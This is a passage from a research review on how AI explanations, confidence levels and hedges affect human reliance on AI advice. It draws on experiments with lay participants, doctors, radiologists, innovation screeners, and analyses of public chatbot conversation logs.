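An explanation might undo a warning for some people and reinforce it for others. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two of their earlier experiments to look for this difference. The 242 participants decided whether to approve loan applications or job candidates. Everyone saw the AI's answer, its confidence and an explanation. Some saw a feature explanation, which showed how much each fact about the applicant affected the answer. Others saw a more general explanation of how the model worked, such as a rule it followed.

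When the AI was right, its confidence mattered more than the kind of explanation. According to the statistical model, people who saw the general explanations decided correctly about 49% of the time when confidence was low and 73% when it was high. At low confidence, feature explanations raised the rate to about 59%.

When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, feature explanations reduced overreliance among people low in need for cognition, from about 28% with general explanations to 11%. Among people high in need for cognition, they raised it from 17% to about 24%. Cau and Spano suggest that concrete details help people who would otherwise copy the AI, while people who enjoy thinking may study the details and convince themselves that the wrong answer is right.

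This evidence is thin because it comes from only 133 decisions. The difference between people low and high in need for cognition was barely significant (p = .041), and the drop among the low scorers was not significant on its own (p = .10). The article's table of coefficients implies changes in the same directions but much higher rates of overreliance for the hiring task, falling from about 81% to 62% among low scorers and rising from 67% to 80% among high scorers. The lower percentages in the text might refer to the loan task, but the text does not specify the task.

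The result also conflicts with Shaw and Nave's experiments, in which people high in need for cognition followed wrong advice less often. Because everyone received some kind of explanation, the data cannot show whether either kind weakened the effect of low confidence. They show only that the better kind of explanation may depend on the reader.

### Whether reasons cancel a hedge

A system could hedge the earlier wrong answer about the Olympics by replying, "I'm not sure, but it seems that Paris has not hosted the Summer Games more often than Tokyo," and then listing the same dates.

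The two experiments led by Kim allow a rough prediction of how people would respond to the hedged answer with its list of dates. In the experiment with Theta, people accepted 78.2% of wrong answers without an explanation and 82.8% of those with one. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 points compared with unhedged answers in the same group, and by about 15 compared with the group that saw no hedges. Subtracting these reductions from 82.8% suggests that roughly 68% to 74% of people would accept the hedged answer, slightly fewer than would accept a plain "No".

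If the hedge had the same effect on an answer without reasons, people would accept "I'm not sure, but I think not" about 63% to 70% of the time. Adding the dates would then reverse between a third and just over half of the drop in acceptance caused by the hedge. For a right answer, the reasons would more than offset the hedge, since explanations raised acceptance of Theta's right answers by 11 points and first-person hedges lowered acceptance of right answers by at most four.

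These figures come from different questions and participants, and they depend on the assumption that the two effects add together. For reasons to cancel a hedge, the hedge would have to lower acceptance less when reasons follow it than when it stands alone. Testing this requires hedged and unhedged answers, each with and without the same reasons. The medical experiment had no answers without supporting text, but it does show that a hedge can still have an effect when such text follows it.

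In the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, the physics answer showed the full working, while the gardening answer was just a list of tips. If reasons cancelled a warning, low confidence should have mattered less for the physics answer, but its effect did not differ significantly between topics. This is weak evidence because physics and gardening differ in many other ways.

The fact-checking experiment comes closest to a proper test because everyone saw a certainty percentage and only some people saw explanations. Without an explanation, people used high-certainty verdicts 20.7 points more often than low-certainty ones. The gap was 15.6 points when people saw an explanation of the verdict and 12.2 when they saw an explanation of the uncertainty. Both explanations seem to have made people pay less attention to the percentage.

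But the gap narrowed in different ways. When the verdict was explained, people mainly used more of the low-certainty verdicts, as they would if the reasons cancelled the warning. When the uncertainty was explained, they mainly used fewer of the high-certainty verdicts, which looks more like added caution. Neither pattern was statistically reliable (p = .749 for the overall difference in how people responded to certainty), and with about 70 people per group, the experiment could have missed a real effect of several points. The evidence suggests that reasons can offset part of a hedge's effect, but not that they cancel it.

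## Professionals, judgement calls and everyday use

Most participants in the experiments so far were online volunteers working on unfamiliar problems. Trained people might use an explanation differently, because they can compare it with what they already know. The hospital staff in the eye-tracking study accepted about as many scheduling suggestions with explanations as without, but only 16 people took part, so larger experiments with doctors give better evidence.

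### Doctors

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI model gave predictions for six of the patients. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of these predictions.

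When clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their accuracy without AI. This gain combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations, which could have alerted clinicians to problems with these models, did not prevent the harm.

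Written reasons might work better than images, because they connect particular findings to a diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested them with 101 American radiologists, who had almost 14 years of medical experience on average. The radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans, and typed their answers instead of choosing from a list. One group worked alone, and the other three had advice from GPT-4 in different forms:

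| Form of advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, explained step by step | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges appear because the researchers reported separate rates for advice with correct and incorrect explanations.

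Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw brief diagnoses (p = .040). However, GPT-4 also got one more of the 20 cases right when it explained step by step. Radiologists followed about nine in ten of its right diagnoses, so that one case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes. But when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, the difference (94.0% against 89.6%) was not significant. They point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the advice may have mattered most.

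Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with lists of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step explanations as with brief diagnoses. The brief diagnoses averaged 63 words and sometimes included reasons, so the experiment mostly compares short explanations with long ones.

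The lists did worst, even though they discussed alternatives, as ChatGPT's successful LSAT explanations had. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, which discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. GPT-4's lists left out the correct diagnosis in a fifth of the cases, whereas the options in an LSAT question always include the correct answer. These results are uncertain because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven cases with the lists, five with the brief diagnoses and four with the step-by-step explanations. Some of those cases may also have been harder than others.

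Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied both doctors and the public. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and judged whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence, while others also saw reasons written by GPT-4V. (Further groups saw heat maps or similar images.)

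When the AI was right, its advice raised these participants' accuracy by 8.6 points without written reasons and 13.4 points with them. When it was wrong, its advice lowered accuracy by 14.6 points without reasons and 21.1 points with them, a statistically significant difference (p = .035). Because there were only two possible answers, the reasons must have raised agreement with the AI by about 4.8 points when it was right and 6.5 points when it was wrong. The reasons raised overall accuracy by about three points because the AI was usually right. If it had been right less than about 58% of the time, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy.

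One example shows why checking an explanation may not help an untrained reader. The AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and its written explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A reader could compare that sentence with the photograph and find it plausible. To reject the diagnosis, they would also need to know that harmless moles can be irregular.

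In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors named the disease in each of 12 photographs. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and by 17.7 points when they also saw written reasons. This difference could be due to chance (p = .268). Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, with or without reasons, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' expertise protected them.

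The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would also show no change in accuracy. A better test would measure how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students. Compared with the doctors, a larger share of the students were never right when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues count these people as deferring to the AI, but the group also includes anyone who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and couldn't name the correct one, which is more likely for someone with less training.

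Written reasons may have helped doctors judge their own accuracy. More confident doctors tended to be more accurate when they saw written reasons (a correlation of 0.49), but confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated without AI (0.08). The difference was statistically significant (p = .018), although the reported statistics imply that the 0.49 correlation comes from only about 26 doctors.

The timing of the AI's advice may matter for professionals too. Some doctors saw the advice before making a diagnosis, and others made their own diagnosis first. Among doctors who saw written reasons, the share who misdiagnosed every case the AI got wrong was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Each of the eight groups had about 19 doctors, so the difference is three or four people.

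### Choosing which ideas to reject

Unlike a medical diagnosis, which can turn out to be right or wrong, many professional decisions, such as which proposals deserve funding, depend partly on taste and priorities. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied one such decision in a real competition. MIT Solve, a programme that supports social enterprises, had invited ideas for making healthcare fairer, and the researchers had 228 people screen 48 entries for the next round.

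Participants made some decisions alone, some with a recommendation from GPT-4 and some with a recommendation and written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, participants were 19 percentage points more likely to match GPT-4's recommendation when they had AI help than when they decided alone. The effect was strongest when GPT-4 recommended rejection. The 19-point figure combines both kinds of AI help, so it does not measure what the reasons added.

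An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), divides the AI's grounds for rejecting an entry into objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, and subjective ones, which call for personal judgement. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds, people followed it 12 points more often if it gave reasons. Reasons made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds or recommended letting the entry through.

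This pattern makes sense if people more readily accept reasons they can't easily check. A screener can check an application for a missing fact but can't look up whether an idea is original enough. A recommendation to reject an idea may also need more justification than one to keep it, since a later round can still remove a weak entry.

The effects were similar for experts and non-experts. However, Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. Some of them may have known the competition well without knowing much about healthcare.

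The researchers also recorded mouse clicks as a sign of how closely people examined the recommendations. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if it had given reasons. They may have found faults by examining the reasons, or they may have disagreed from the start and then looked for a way to justify their decision.

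Both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than screening without AI, according to later in-depth evaluations by experts. But Lane and colleagues found that adding reasons brought no further improvement, even though people followed the recommendations more when they came with reasons. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a trade-press article about the research, reports that the reasons led people to reject substantially more ideas that an expert panel wanted to keep. The researchers believe people read the persuasive text instead of checking the recommendation themselves.

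### What agreement means when no answer is correct

When an expert panel decides the correct answers, a decision counts as wrong if it differs from the panel's. This is a useful standard if the panel members are better informed than the screener. But when experts disagree among themselves, the same decision could count as overreliance under one panel and good judgement under another.

Some decisions have no correct answer, even with perfect information. Suppose a city can spend its budget on either a library or a swimming pool, and both plans are sound. An adviser who accepts an AI's case for the library has not accepted a wrong answer, so by definition there is no overreliance. The acceptance rates *R* and *W* from the earlier formulas are also undefined here, because both depend on whether the AI was right.

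Researchers can still measure how much the AI influenced people. They need to choose at random which option it favours. Let *a* be the share of people who choose the library when the AI favours the library, and *b* the share who choose it when the AI favours the pool. The AI's influence is *a* − *b*. If it favours each option equally often, then:

agreement = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*)

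People who ignored the AI would therefore agree with it half the time, however much they preferred one of the options.

For example, suppose 80% of people choose the library when the AI favours it, and 30% choose the library when the AI favours the pool. The AI's influence is the difference, 50 points, where 100 would mean that the AI determined every decision. People agree with the AI 75% of the time.

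If everyone hears a case for the favoured option, this figure does not show how much of the influence comes from the reasons. Researchers could measure that by showing some people only the recommendation and others the same recommendation with reasons, then comparing *a* − *b* between the groups. Asking people to justify their choices would be less informative, because someone who repeats the AI's arguments may have adopted them only after choosing, to defend the choice.

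Strong influence may be fine when both options are defensible, since someone with no strong preference might reasonably let the AI decide to save time. It is more worrying if people stop using what only they know, as participants in the hiring experiment did to some extent when they saw the AI's reasoning. An organisation that asks ten advisers may also want independent views, but if they all consult the same AI, their answers may mostly repeat its view.

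Researchers can also measure careful thought without an answer key. After people choose, researchers could show them an equally good case for the other option and let them reconsider. If many people switch, their first choice probably depended on which case they heard first. People who had already considered both sides should switch less often, but so would people who are merely stubborn.

### Ordinary conversations with chatbots

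Outside experiments, people ask their own questions and can stop reading whenever they like. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers together with the user's next message. The data came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users of several chatbots had made public, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share for research.

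A language model classified the users' messages. In 368,644 cases, the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user had responded to it. Biswas and Lin count checking and challenging as scrutiny. A user checks by asking for evidence, an explanation of the grounds for a claim, or confirmation, as in "What is your source?", and challenges by disputing the answer or offering a correction. Users who carry on without doing either count as accepting the answer.

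Users scrutinised 28.7% of these answers (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat), but the rate varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, the top tenth had rates of about 71% or more. These high-scrutiny conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

Users who had just scrutinised an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to scrutinise the next one. This difference almost disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation. Most of the repetition therefore reflects lasting differences between conversations, such as the topic or the user, rather than one sceptical question leading people to ask more.

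Several features of an answer were associated with more scrutiny. For each feature, the table shows how common checking and challenging were relative to accepting, compared with answers that lacked the feature. A value of 1.10 means the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher when the answer had the feature, after adjusting for topic, answer length and other differences.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
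|---|---|---|
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggestion to verify the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

The figures for web addresses come from a less detailed model that adjusted for the platform but not the exact version of the chatbot.

Expressions of uncertainty made little difference, perhaps partly because they were too common to work as warnings. Using word lists, the researchers found them in 62% of Grok's answers. In the medical experiment, however, people reported searching the web noticeably more often after first-person hedges. Chat records would not show such searches.

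Biswas and Lin did not measure whether an answer came with reasons. The closest feature they measured was a visible reasoning trace, which was associated more with challenging than with checking in ShareChat, but more with checking in WildChat. Together, the features of an answer predicted the user's response only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.551). The opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation did a little better (0.592).

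The answers also gave users few direct ways to check them. About 32% used language that suggested outside support, such as references to research or experts, but only 1.3% contained a web address. A small manual check suggested that about a third of the answers counted in the 32% were wrongly flagged, which would lower that figure to about 21%. Some platforms show sources in ways that the released records did not preserve.

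These records can't show that any feature caused people to check an answer. Chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, and users might doubt those answers however they were worded. A user who is already sceptical may ask for sources, receive a link and then ask another sceptical question. Adjusting for topic removes only part of this problem, because questions about the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty.

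The records also don't show whether the answers were right, so a challenge could be a good correction or a user's mistake. People who look up a fact elsewhere and then continue the conversation count as accepting the answer, and those who leave without replying are not in the data. The true rate of checking could therefore be well above 28.7%. A human reviewer agreed with the language model's label on about nine in ten of the messages it marked as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many such messages it missed.

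A chatbot company could directly test the effect of showing reasons by randomly giving some users short answers, with the reasons one click away, and others the usual full replies. For questions with known answers, it could compare how often people in each group corrected the chatbot's mistakes and how often they disputed its correct answers.
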